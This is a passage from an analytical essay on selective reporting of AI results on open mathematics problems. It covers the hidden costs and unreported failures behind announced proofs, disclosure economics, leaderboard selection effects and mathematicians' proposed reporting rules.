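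Even so, failures on other problems added less to the cost here than they probably did in August. Including all the other work multiplies the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof by 2.3, compared with 50 for the August results if the rumour is right. The main reason is probably that OpenAI cut the less promising attempts short.

### Checking an estimate against other evidence

The tokens per agent-hour calculated for Navier–Stokes also provide a check on the October estimate. At those rates, one agent working for three hours would write between 400,000 and 1 million tokens, costing about $20 to $50. This is below the $100 minimum in Leech and colleagues' range. Both figures could be right if ChatGPT Pro follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, so that one hour of its thinking contains several agent-hours.

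The August figure gives another check. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 per million output tokens in September, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. At that price, $2,000 pays for at most 100 million output tokens, or 10 million for each of the ten results. Leech and colleagues guessed 1 to 20 million for an October result. Ten million tokens would cost $500 at GPT-6 Astra's price, so both checks point to the lower half of the $100 to $1,000 range. If unsolved problems cost the same as solved ones, the October total would then be no more than about $2 million. But the October model was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI might charge more for it.

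Outsiders have misjudged the price of running unreleased models before. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the Arc Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, estimated that the strongest version cost about $3,000 per task. A few months later it raised the estimate to around $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The foundation was wrong by a factor of ten even though it had tested the model itself, so an estimate based on a press release should have at least as wide a margin of error.

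Anyone can rerun the same problems on a released model. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an accidental experiment of this kind. In 2016, Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of the ten August results. About a month before hearing of OpenAI's proof, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the full version, and it made little progress. One failure is almost no evidence of the odds for a newer model, but it does show that an available model did not solve the problem easily. Once a proof is public, a model may find it online or have learned it in training, so a useful rerun needs an older model without internet access, or a similar problem that is still open.

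Outsiders can use public lists of problems to calculate a minimum success rate even when a company doesn't reveal how many it tried. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include apparent proofs of 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI tried its model on all 500, the success rate was 18%, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher. The 18% is about twice the rate for all 4,000 problems, so an outsider who relied on this list alone would have overestimated the overall rate.

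### What the attempts cost the company

All of these estimates use API prices, and OpenAI's own spending may have been far lower. ChatGPT Pro starts at $100 a month, according to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing*. If three hours of its thinking used $100 to $1,000 worth of tokens, a subscriber who ran one such problem every day would get $3,000 to $30,000 worth of tokens a month for $100. Usage limits may prevent this, and OpenAI may lose money on its heaviest users. But a gap that large also suggests that running the model costs much less than the API price, or that the token estimate is too high.

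The cost of an attempt also depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. OpenAI pays for its computing capacity whether or not the chips are busy, so a run on idle chips adds little beyond the electricity. If the run takes chips away from paying customers, OpenAI also loses those sales, which may be close to the API price. Outsiders can rarely tell which applied.

Some solutions have no separate cost, because they come out of tests a company would have run anyway. OpenAI confirmed in August that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. In the company's account of the first First Proof round, OpenAI researcher James R. Lee described trying the ten problems over a weekend on a model still in training. It solved two straight away. As training continued, it solved at least three more by the company's estimate, including the sixth problem and, two days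 later, the fourth.

Any earlier runs at the fourth problem were failed attempts, so they belong in the cost of its solution. OpenAI would also have learned from them whether the training was working, so it could reasonably charge the whole expense to model development and record the proof as free. A buyer running the finished model on a new problem can ignore the failures of the half-trained versions. But a comparison of the cost of AI research with the cost of employing mathematicians should include those failures and some share of the training cost.

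## Why are failed attempts rarely reported?

Noam Brown acknowledged in August, in a remark quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. He did not say how many or why the announcement left the number out, so outsiders have to guess at the reason. OpenAI may have wanted the results to look as impressive as possible, or it may not have had a usable record of its failures. It may also have followed the habit of mathematicians, who publish theorems and rarely mention failed attempts. All of these explanations could be true together, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

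### Marketing and rivalry

The August announcement promoted OpenAI's products as well as its theorems. OpenAI credited the results to "our next major model" and began by reminding readers that it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to ChatGPT. A count of failures would have weakened that message. theHigherGeometer calculated a success rate of about 2% from the rumoured 500 problems, and called that rate "a lot less shiny" than news of a model making huge progress on a problem that staff had just shown it.

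Mathematicians have complained about the publicity. In September, nine of them formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with practical support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) urges companies not to treat mathematical results as "marketing vehicles". One of the nine, Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, expects the companies to spin whatever the group says to suit a "PR machine" far bigger than anything mathematicians could create. The blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI did not run its older model on the same ten problems for comparison, presumably because that would have been "worse marketing". These are all outsiders' opinions. The text of the August announcement is plainly promotional, but it is an inference that OpenAI left out the failures for that reason.

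Rivalry gives companies a reason not to report failures. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable to solve five of the ten August problems within 24 hours of starting on them, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The commentator Gary Marcus then mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. A list of OpenAI's failures would have given Anthropic a better target, because solving even one of those problems would have suggested that Claude could do something Astra could not. Competitors could also have used the list to avoid spending money on the same problems.

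Rivalry is a reasonable explanation for why companies don't name the problems their AI systems failed to solve, since the names would give competitors targets. It doesn't explain well why they also withhold the number of those problems, which would reveal no targets. Recruitment may be another motive, since a company that hires research mathematicians benefits from a reputation for proving theorems, though this is a guess.

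In a reply to Brown, Sichu Lu hoped that OpenAI was keeping a record of everything that went wrong, because the record was probably worth more to the future of mathematics than the successes. If Lu is right, publishing it would mostly help mathematicians and rival companies, while OpenAI would do the work and face the embarrassment.

### Incomplete records

The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear records of their transcripts for the first First Proof round, in February. OpenAI later added an appendix of example prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models", which suggests that it could not publish the originals. Without transcripts, even OpenAI may not know how many attempts came before the "best of a few" that it submitted.

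Employees also try problems informally. Yu Bai of OpenAI wrote in August that he had been "throwing a few open questions of mine at Astra". OpenAI might well have announced any resulting proof, but failed attempts probably never entered an official count. A company can keep careful records of its planned tests and still overstate its success rate by adding informal successes but not informal failures.

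It is also hard to decide when an attempt has failed. Anyone who listed the fourth First Proof problem as a failure in February, while OpenAI's model was still in training, would have had to correct the list within days. Brown said in August that the computing could be pushed much further. Staff who think this way may regard an unsolved problem as unfinished work. A fixed budget removes this difficulty, because an attempt that reaches the limit without a solution has failed at that budget, even if a later attempt succeeds.

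The cost of checking proofs is a weaker excuse for not reporting failures. A company has little reason to pay experts to find the exact mistake in a proof that looks wrong, but it can still state how many problems it tried and how many solutions it has confirmed, and describe the rest as unconfirmed.

Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle either. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jérôme Buzzi pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested "in the slightest". He was writing about publication standards in general, but the point applies equally to records of failed attempts. OpenAI could add up the tokens behind ten successes in August, so it probably had similar data for failed runs in the same evaluation.

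On 29 September, AGMAI recommended that companies releasing many results at once explain how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. On 6 October, OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems attempted and said that it had drawn on the group's advice. Such a quick response suggests that a lack of records was not the main obstacle to reporting by then. However, OpenAI had already been consulting AGMAI, so it may have started keeping count with publication in mind.

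### Custom in mathematics

Mathematicians did not publish lists of failures before AI either. A journal paper normally contains a theorem and its proof. The author may have spent years on approaches that failed, but these seldom appear unless the obstacle is interesting enough to be a theorem itself. AGMAI's norms for authors reflect this. Authors should understand their argument, check that it is correct and take responsibility for it, but none of these duties applies to an argument they abandoned.

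Mathematicians have a good reason not to report failed attempts. A drug trial that finds no effect gives doctors evidence they need about the drug, but a failure to prove a conjecture is very weak evidence that the conjecture is false. It mostly reflects the mathematician's methods, time and luck. When an AI system fails, however, buyers and researchers want to know about the system's methods, how long it ran and how much it relied on luck. Leaving out failures therefore makes much less sense when an announcement is about a model as well as a theorem.

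Henry Yuen tried and failed to solve the quantum parallel repetition problem with GPT-5.5, but he mentioned this only in his public reaction to OpenAI's proof. If OpenAI hadn't solved the problem, he would have had little reason to mention his attempt. Presumably many other mathematicians have tried models on their favourite problems and told nobody.

Human failure rates are just as poorly known. Readers can't tell from an "open" label on a list of problems whether hundreds of people have worked on a problem or hardly anyone. One commenter quoted by thezvi joked that AI successes in other fields look devastating, but that in the commenter's own field the AI has merely beaten "dan", the only person to try the problem seriously in a decade. So nobody can properly compare an AI system's success rate on open problems with mathematicians' success rate.

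Even people who set out to record AI failures miss most of them. Terence Tao started a wiki on GitHub where volunteers track what AI systems have contributed to the Erdős problems. It includes negative results, with a warning that this part of the record is highly incomplete. The volunteers are not selling a model, so marketing can't be the whole explanation for the gaps. They depend on people to report their own attempts, and somebody who got nothing useful from a chatbot has little reason to write it up.

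### The file drawer

Psychologists call this kind of loss the "file drawer problem." In *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), Robert Rosenthal considered what happens when researchers publish the studies that find an effect and leave the rest in a drawer. When no effect exists, about one study in twenty will still appear to find one by the usual standard of significance. In the worst case, journals contain only those false positives, and the other 95% of studies go unpublished.

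Nobody can count the studies in the drawers, so Rosenthal calculated how many there would have to be to cancel the published result. Suppose that K published studies have an average z-score of Z, where the z-score measures how far a result is from what chance alone would usually produce. Then the number of unpublished studies, averaging no effect at all, that would bring the combined evidence down to the edge of significance is

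X = (K × Z)² / 2.706 − K

where 2.706 is the square of the one-sided 5% threshold, 1.645. For ten published studies with an average z-score of 2, this gives about 138. If it is hard to believe that 138 such studies exist, the published finding is fairly safe.

In psychology, unreported failures can mean that a published finding is false, because the published studies may be the ones that succeeded by luck. In mathematics, a proof that has passed a sound check is correct no matter how many other problems the model failed on, but unreported failures can still make a claim about the model's success rate false. For example, ten solutions support the claim that a model solves at least one problem in ten only if there were no more than 90 failures. The rumour about OpenAI's August results implies about 490 failures.

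Rosenthal's problem can also arise without anyone planning to mislead. Researchers may never write up a null result because they expect a journal to reject it. This explanation fits the Erdős wiki and Yuen's failed attempt well, but it fits the August announcement less well because OpenAI was already writing about those runs and could have added the number in one sentence.

### Why silence should count as bad news

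If companies choose what to publish, readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, studied this kind of inference in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it to buyers or stay silent, but cannot lie. Sellers with good products will speak up, so buyers should suspect the ones who don't. As a result, nearly every seller ends up disclosing.

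Suppose five AI companies have success rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers know this range but not which company has which rate.

1. If every company stays silent, readers assume the average, 6%, for each. The companies at 8% and 10% look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that a silent company has a rate of 2%, 4% or 6%, and they assume 4%. The company at 6% publishes.
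3. Readers lower their estimate for the remaining two to 3%, so the company at 4% publishes.
4. Only the company at 2% is still silent, and its silence reveals its rate as surely as a press release would.

Economists call this process unravelling. Under it, companies would reveal their failures without a law requiring them to, but that has not happened with AI and open problems. The argument depends on several conditions, and relaxing any of them lets more companies stay silent. The table uses the same five rates to show what happens if each company publishes only when doing so improves its standing with readers.

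| Change to the example | Rates of companies that choose silence | What readers assume about a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Publishing costs a company as much as losing 1.5 percentage points | 2% and 4% | 3% |
| Each company has a 50% chance of having kept no count | 2% and 4% | 5.1% |
| Three in five readers ignore silence and assume 6% | 2% and 4% | 4.8% on average |
| All three changes together | 2%, 4% and 6% | 5.7% on average |

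The 5.1% is the average rate across all silent companies. Half of all companies have no count, and their average rate is 6%. Another 20% have a count but hide it, and their average is 3%. Readers can't tell these groups apart, so companies with poor results benefit from the ones that kept no records. Ronald Dye established the general result in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). With all three changes together, readers would estimate the worst company's rate at nearly three times its true value.

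### Which conditions fail here

The theory requires that readers can verify what a company discloses. They can check a published proof in Lean, but they have no similar way to check a count of failures. A company could leave out a hundred failures without anyone outside being able to tell. Careful readers may therefore distrust even an honest count, which gives companies less reason to publish one.

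Readers must also agree on what counts as a good rate. A company that chose ambitious problems might reasonably fear a comparison like the one Leech and colleagues drew between OpenAI's October rate and its earlier 45%. It could avoid this by publishing the list of problems, but that would show rivals what to target.

Some readers noticed the missing failures in August. Willison and Frank Calegari wrote about them within a day, and Harvey called the denominator "the missing number" later that week. But these are people who write about AI or mathematics, and most readers probably saw only the ten results and the price. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of inattention in the laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player often hid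 low numbers, and the second guessed too high when shown nothing. If people make this mistake in a simple game where they know someone is choosing what to show them, readers of a press release will probably make it too.

Readers also can't be sure that a company has a count to hide. After February, they could reasonably suspect that OpenAI had no count. That became less plausible in October, when the company reported a total of about 4,000. If OpenAI now announces new results without saying how many problems it tried, the omission will be a worse sign than it would have been in August.

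The theory may also explain why OpenAI published an unflattering number in October. AGMAI had collected more than 600 responses from mathematicians and publicly asked for a count of failures a week earlier, so many more readers would have noticed if OpenAI had left it out. The 9% rate was also better than the 2% already circulating as Persiflage's rumour. These reasons are speculative, and OpenAI may simply have accepted AGMAI's argument that the information is useful.

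### The case for leaving failures out

Some people would say that the cost of failed attempts doesn't matter. A checked proof is valid whether it cost $200 or $20 million, and nobody asks mathematicians how many times they failed before finding a proof. One success is enough to show that an AI system can do something no AI system had done before. As thezvi put it, OpenAI was first to "actually Do The Thing and publish a result", and "that's what counts". Prices also fall so quickly that an accurate cost may soon be out of date.

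This argument is correct about the truth of the theorem. Unreported failures give no reason to doubt that non-sofic groups exist, and a mathematician who only wants to use the result can ignore what OpenAI spent on it. If the August announcement had contained only theorems and proofs, the case for demanding a list of failures would be much weaker.

OpenAI's announcement said the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, so readers could fairly ask what else was spent to get them. Unlike a mathematician working in her notebooks, OpenAI also charges by the token for work on the next theorem.

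The argument from a single success is also sound but narrow, because one success does not establish the odds of solving the next problem. For example, Alpöge's five solutions show that Claude Fable could solve half of a list of problems that another model had already solved, but its success rate on problems that no model has solved is probably much lower.

If a company doesn't report the cost of its failures because prices fall quickly, it has the same reason to leave out the cost of its successes. Old failures can also remain useful after prices have changed. If OpenAI had published the problems that its August model failed to solve, anyone could run a newer model on the ones that are still open and measure how much it had improved.

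## How does selective reporting distort judgements of AI capability?

An announced solution shows that a model can solve at least one open problem. To judge how often it succeeds, readers also need to know how many problems its developer tried. If a model can solve 1% of open problems and its developer tries it on 300, the chance of at least one solution is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A model that can solve 95% of open problems has the same chance if its developer tries it on just one. Both developers are equally likely to have a solution to announce, even though the second model is 95 times as likely to solve the next problem.

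A reader might think a new model's success rate on open problems is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and then hear that the model has solved one. How much this should change the reader's estimate depends on how many problems the company tried, which the proof doesn't show. If the company tried only that problem, a model with the higher rate was 20 times as likely to solve it, so the reader should now be 95% confident in the higher rate. If the company tried 300 problems, even a model with the lower rate would probably have solved at least one, so the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%.

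A longer list of solutions is better evidence of a model's capability only if readers know roughly how many problems it tried. A model with a 1% success rate has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving ten or more problems if it tries 300, but it would solve ten on average if it tried 1,000.

### Ten solutions from 12 problems or from 500

The table compares two companies that each publish ten solutions and spend $200 on every problem they try.

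| | 12 problems tried | 500 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by problems | 83% | 2% |
| Range of true rates consistent with the result | 56–97% | 1.1–3.4% |
| Chance of solving at least one of five similar problems | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| Cost per solution | $240 | $10,000 |

Suppose two companies publish the same number of solutions, but one tried 12 problems and the other tried far more. A customer with one problem to solve would be right to pay the first company and would probably waste money on the second. If neither company reports how many problems it tried, the customer has no reason to prefer either. The number of published solutions doesn't help the customer choose, because a company can double it by trying the same model on twice as many problems.

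Selective reporting distorts price estimates in the same way, even when an independent analyst makes them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimated that the computing needed to solve an open problem cost $110 on average, based on the nine solved problems with usable data. Binder calls such estimates highly uncertain because AI companies publish so little of the necessary information. The average covers only successful solutions. It also excludes Navier–Stokes, at an estimated $2.7 million, as an outlier, and including it would raise the average to about $270,000.

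When a capability seems to appear also depends on how many problems a company tries. A model with a constant 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of solving at least one of ten problems in March, and a 95% chance with 300 problems in August. If the only success comes in August, outsiders will probably conclude that the model improved over the summer, even though only the number of problems changed.

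Early announcements can also give a false idea of what kind of mathematics AI is good at. The Jacobian result was a counterexample, and the unit distance result was a disproof. Some people speculated in 2026 that language models were especially good at finding counterexamples. By December, many more results were available, and Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI solutions to much-studied problems, compared with a quarter of the solutions people had found over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The early impression may have come from the small number of results rather than from hidden failures, but a fuller record would have corrected it sooner either way.

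Unreported failures don't weaken the evidence that a theorem is true or that the system can sometimes prove one like it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like the unit distance disproof as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Even a complete count of failures would not show how hard the problems were. When Epoch AI launched its test of open problems, its *FrontierMath* explained that earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems were hard to interpret, partly because nobody knew how hard people had tried to solve them. The test includes only problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

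### The Erdős claim of October 2025

The best-known false claim about AI and open problems was about how many problems AI had solved, not how many it had tried. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

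"Listed as open" and "previously unsolved" mean different things. The list was Thomas Bloom's website, which he began in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which Erdős problems people had solved or forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The label on his site depends partly on which papers he knows about. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Under the definition used here, the number of new solutions fell from ten to none.

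Gary Marcus reports that 100,000 people viewed a similar post by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, and that mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours. Bubeck deleted the post the next day, saying that people had misunderstood him. The correction was quick because the problems were public and Bloom could identify the error himself. If OpenAI had published ten new proofs and left out 490 failures, outsiders could not have corrected the resulting impression of its AI's ability so easily.

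Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 found the references, and people at OpenAI, not the model, described the results as new solutions. Olson also took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", but seven months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

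### Publishing the best of many versions

Companies can also hide weaker versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models using votes from users, who compare two models' answers and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and submit the score of only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the study covered.

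In the study's simulation, a company that tested ten versions raised its best score by about 100 points. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests. In tests on the live site, entering even a few versions could produce large gains, and some advantage appeared even when the versions were identical.

Choosing the best of several scores can raise the reported result even when the models are identical, because each score includes luck. The best of ten scores drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If luck gave the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the best of ten identical models would add about 15 points. A gain of 100 points from luck alone would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the simulated gain probably reflects real differences between versions as well as luck.

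When a company tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of the gain comes from real differences between the versions and part comes from luck. The company deserves a higher score for the real differences, because they make the product better. The part that comes from luck should disappear when new users vote on the same model. A fairer procedure would choose the best version using one set of votes and publish its score from another. Companies that could afford to build and test more versions would still have an advantage, but picking the luckiest result would no longer raise their published scores.

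If a company tests ten versions of a model on the same ten open problems and reports only the best result, the reported success rate has the same weakness as a leaderboard score chosen the same way.

### How AI can look weaker than it is

Companies and users leave out successes too. OpenAI's ten August results, for example, may not include everything its model had solved. Mathematicians also use public models in work that never appears in a company announcement. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The true shares may be higher, since some authors may not disclose the help. These shares can't be used to estimate a success rate, because a mathematician who got nothing from a model has no result to post.

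Small test budgets can also hide ability. In the second round of First Proof, public models solved none of the ten problems in 30 minutes, but the competing systems passed seven between them in 24 hours. A single run can be misleading too. Axios reports that Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis after an initial run had failed. Claude then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, generated 31 million output tokens, and improved a related bound.

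Results from one company's system can understate what AI as a whole can do. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that each solved several problems the other could not, and that AI systems solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partially. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, said the systems did better than he had expected.

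Readers who know that companies hide failures can also overestimate how many there were. If a company publishes 10 solutions after trying 12 problems, a reader who assumes it tried 500 will estimate a success rate of 2% instead of 83%. The error is equally large if the company tried 500 problems and the reader assumes it tried 12.

Before OpenAI's October release, readers who relied on the rumoured 2% success rate for August would have expected a rate nearly five times too low, while those who relied on the 45% attributed to an earlier announcement would have expected one about five times too high.

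#### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters have expected too little of AI, even though selective reporting should make people expect too much. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that readers would have done fairly well by assuming that anything company leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

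Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

Leading mathematicians were also surprised. In a July 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he added that the obstacles to such work might soon disappear. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof 16 months later. About a month before that proof, Tao estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

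Distrust of announcements probably doesn't explain most of these errors. Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, where every failed problem lowers the score. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the recent acceleration would last. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

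Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also close on several other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. So forecasters generally underestimated AI, but not in every group or on every question.

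People can also underestimate future progress while overestimating the models they have now. Someone might see ten solutions in August, conclude that the model can solve most open problems, and still expect the Riemann hypothesis to take decades. So although Todd's results suggest that any exaggeration caused by selective reporting was not enough to make most forecasters too optimistic about the future, they don't show that selective reporting is harmless.

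#### A list that no company chose

Binder's essay offers a check on both kinds of error. With help from Claude Fable, Binder ranked open problems by how often titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, mention them. Between May and 2 December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 95 of the top 300, or about 32%.

| Rank by mentions | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of the group | Average share resolved per year, 1975–2025 |
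|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% | 1.1% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% | 1.3% |

Companies can't improve these shares by keeping quiet about failures, because an unsolved problem stays on the list whether or not anyone admits to trying it. If companies tried only some of the 300, their success rate on the ones they tried was higher than 32%. Binder acknowledges that several of the proofs may be flawed, but even then the pace would be far above the historical norm. The top 100 alone had 32 solutions in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

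A reader who applied the rumoured 2% August rate to this list would have expected six solutions, or nine using the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. The actual number was 95, so both forecasts would have been at least ten times too low. The comparison is a little unfair, since those rates describe one model, while several companies and many people contributed to the solutions, some of them with newer models. But it shows that readers can badly underestimate what AI will achieve if they treat a low success rate as a limit.

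The list is much less useful for judging reliability or price. It counts problems, so a solution found on the thousandth attempt counts the same as one found on the first. Famous problems may also have received more effort than others, which Binder suggests is one reason AI has resolved five of the top ten.

### How people have reacted

A survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence of how the announcements affected people. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, published it on 29 October. DeepTech reports that they had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions. The survey asked whether respondents' likelihood of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen, according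 to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

The other answers were similarly negative. Romero reports that 77% felt less motivated to do mathematical research and 10% felt more motivated, while 76% expected permanent academic jobs to be harder to find and 7% expected them to be easier to find. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said they would be "very unhappy" and six said "very happy". Of the respondents, 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. Even so, DeepTech reports that about 17% of the 268 respondents paid $200 a month for the top tier of ChatGPT Pro, more often because they feared falling behind than because they liked the tool.

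Almost all of the survey answers came in before OpenAI's October release, and so before the company disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. The survey did not ask respondents to estimate a success rate, so their answers can't show whether a record that left out the failures led them to think AI was better than it was. A student could know that a model fails on 98% of open problems and still sensibly worry about competing with it, since the model can try thousands of them and may soon improve. Many of the largest results came after the survey.

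The survey also has a selection problem. The questionnaire spread informally and people chose whether to answer, so the most worried may have been the most likely to respond. The 70% figure covers only the 268 people who replied, and the share among all early-career mathematicians could be lower or higher.

None of this evidence measures how much hidden failures have changed the public's view of AI. The 100,000 views of Bubeck's post show how far the false claim spread, but not how many people believed it or later saw the correction. Todd compared forecasts with events but did not test whether knowing about the failures would have changed people's forecasts. The laboratory game in the previous section, in which players guessed too high when shown nothing, is closer to direct evidence. But those players were guessing secret numbers, whereas readers of AI news bring their own opinions about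 AI and the companies.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by showing everyone the same ten solutions, telling some people that the model had tried 12 problems, telling others that it had tried 500, and giving the rest no number. Everyone would estimate the chance that the model solves the next problem. If people who saw no number answered like those who saw 12, that would suggest they were overlooking the failures. If they answered like those who saw 500, they would already be assuming that the company had hidden many failures, so a company with only two would gain by publishing its count.

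## What reporting rules would make success rates visible?

Mathematicians proposed rules for AI results months before OpenAI's October release. In June 2026, a working group that grew out of a conference at Leiden University published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The working group wants every paper to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", in which authors describe the software and computing they used.

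The group also objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information experts need to evaluate them. It warns that companies present success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning ability, which can mislead the public. Mathematicians who work with companies should meet at least the same standards as their colleagues elsewhere.

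These standards would do little to reveal failures. An author who followed them would report the computing behind a proof, but the declaration has no rule about attempts that produced no proof. This is understandable, since the declaration is mainly for people writing papers, and a failed attempt rarely leads to one. The working group also acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

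### The advisory group's recommendations

According to Hairer, AGMAI, the group of nine mathematicians that asked for a count of failures in September, grew out of OpenAI's response to a statement by mathematicians. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by 22 September. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, as they explained on Tao's blog in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

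The members are unpaid and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. Hairer conceded that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that companies can ignore their advice. But he thought that mathematicians who refused to give advice would be in a poor position to complain afterwards, and that OpenAI could then portray them as "out of touch luddites".

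OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September that the company's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. For its first task, AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release such results, and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, and says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected, so the survey is only a rough guide to what mathematicians want.

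AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that carry on anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Stricter rules apply to results that nobody yet understands.

Two of those rules are directly relevant to success rates. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing. If it releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. AGMAI also wants to know how AI came to be used on each problem. The answer would help readers tell whether the problem came from a fixed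 list or was one that an employee already suspected the model could solve.

A company could follow all of these rules without revealing what its failures cost. AGMAI asks for the cost of each released result, but only for the number of failures. Even if the exact cost of all 372 October results were known, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of more than eight under the earlier range of assumptions about unsolved problems. A company could remove this uncertainty by reporting a single number, its total spending on all attempts.

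"Comparable difficulty" is also hard to apply, because mathematicians have no agreed scale for the difficulty of open problems. A company could decide that every problem its model failed to solve was much harder than the ones it solved, and report almost no comparable failures. Requiring companies to list every problem they tried would be simpler, and would let readers judge the difficulty themselves.

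### Checking the October release

The table compares OpenAI's release, a week later, with the group's recommendations.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
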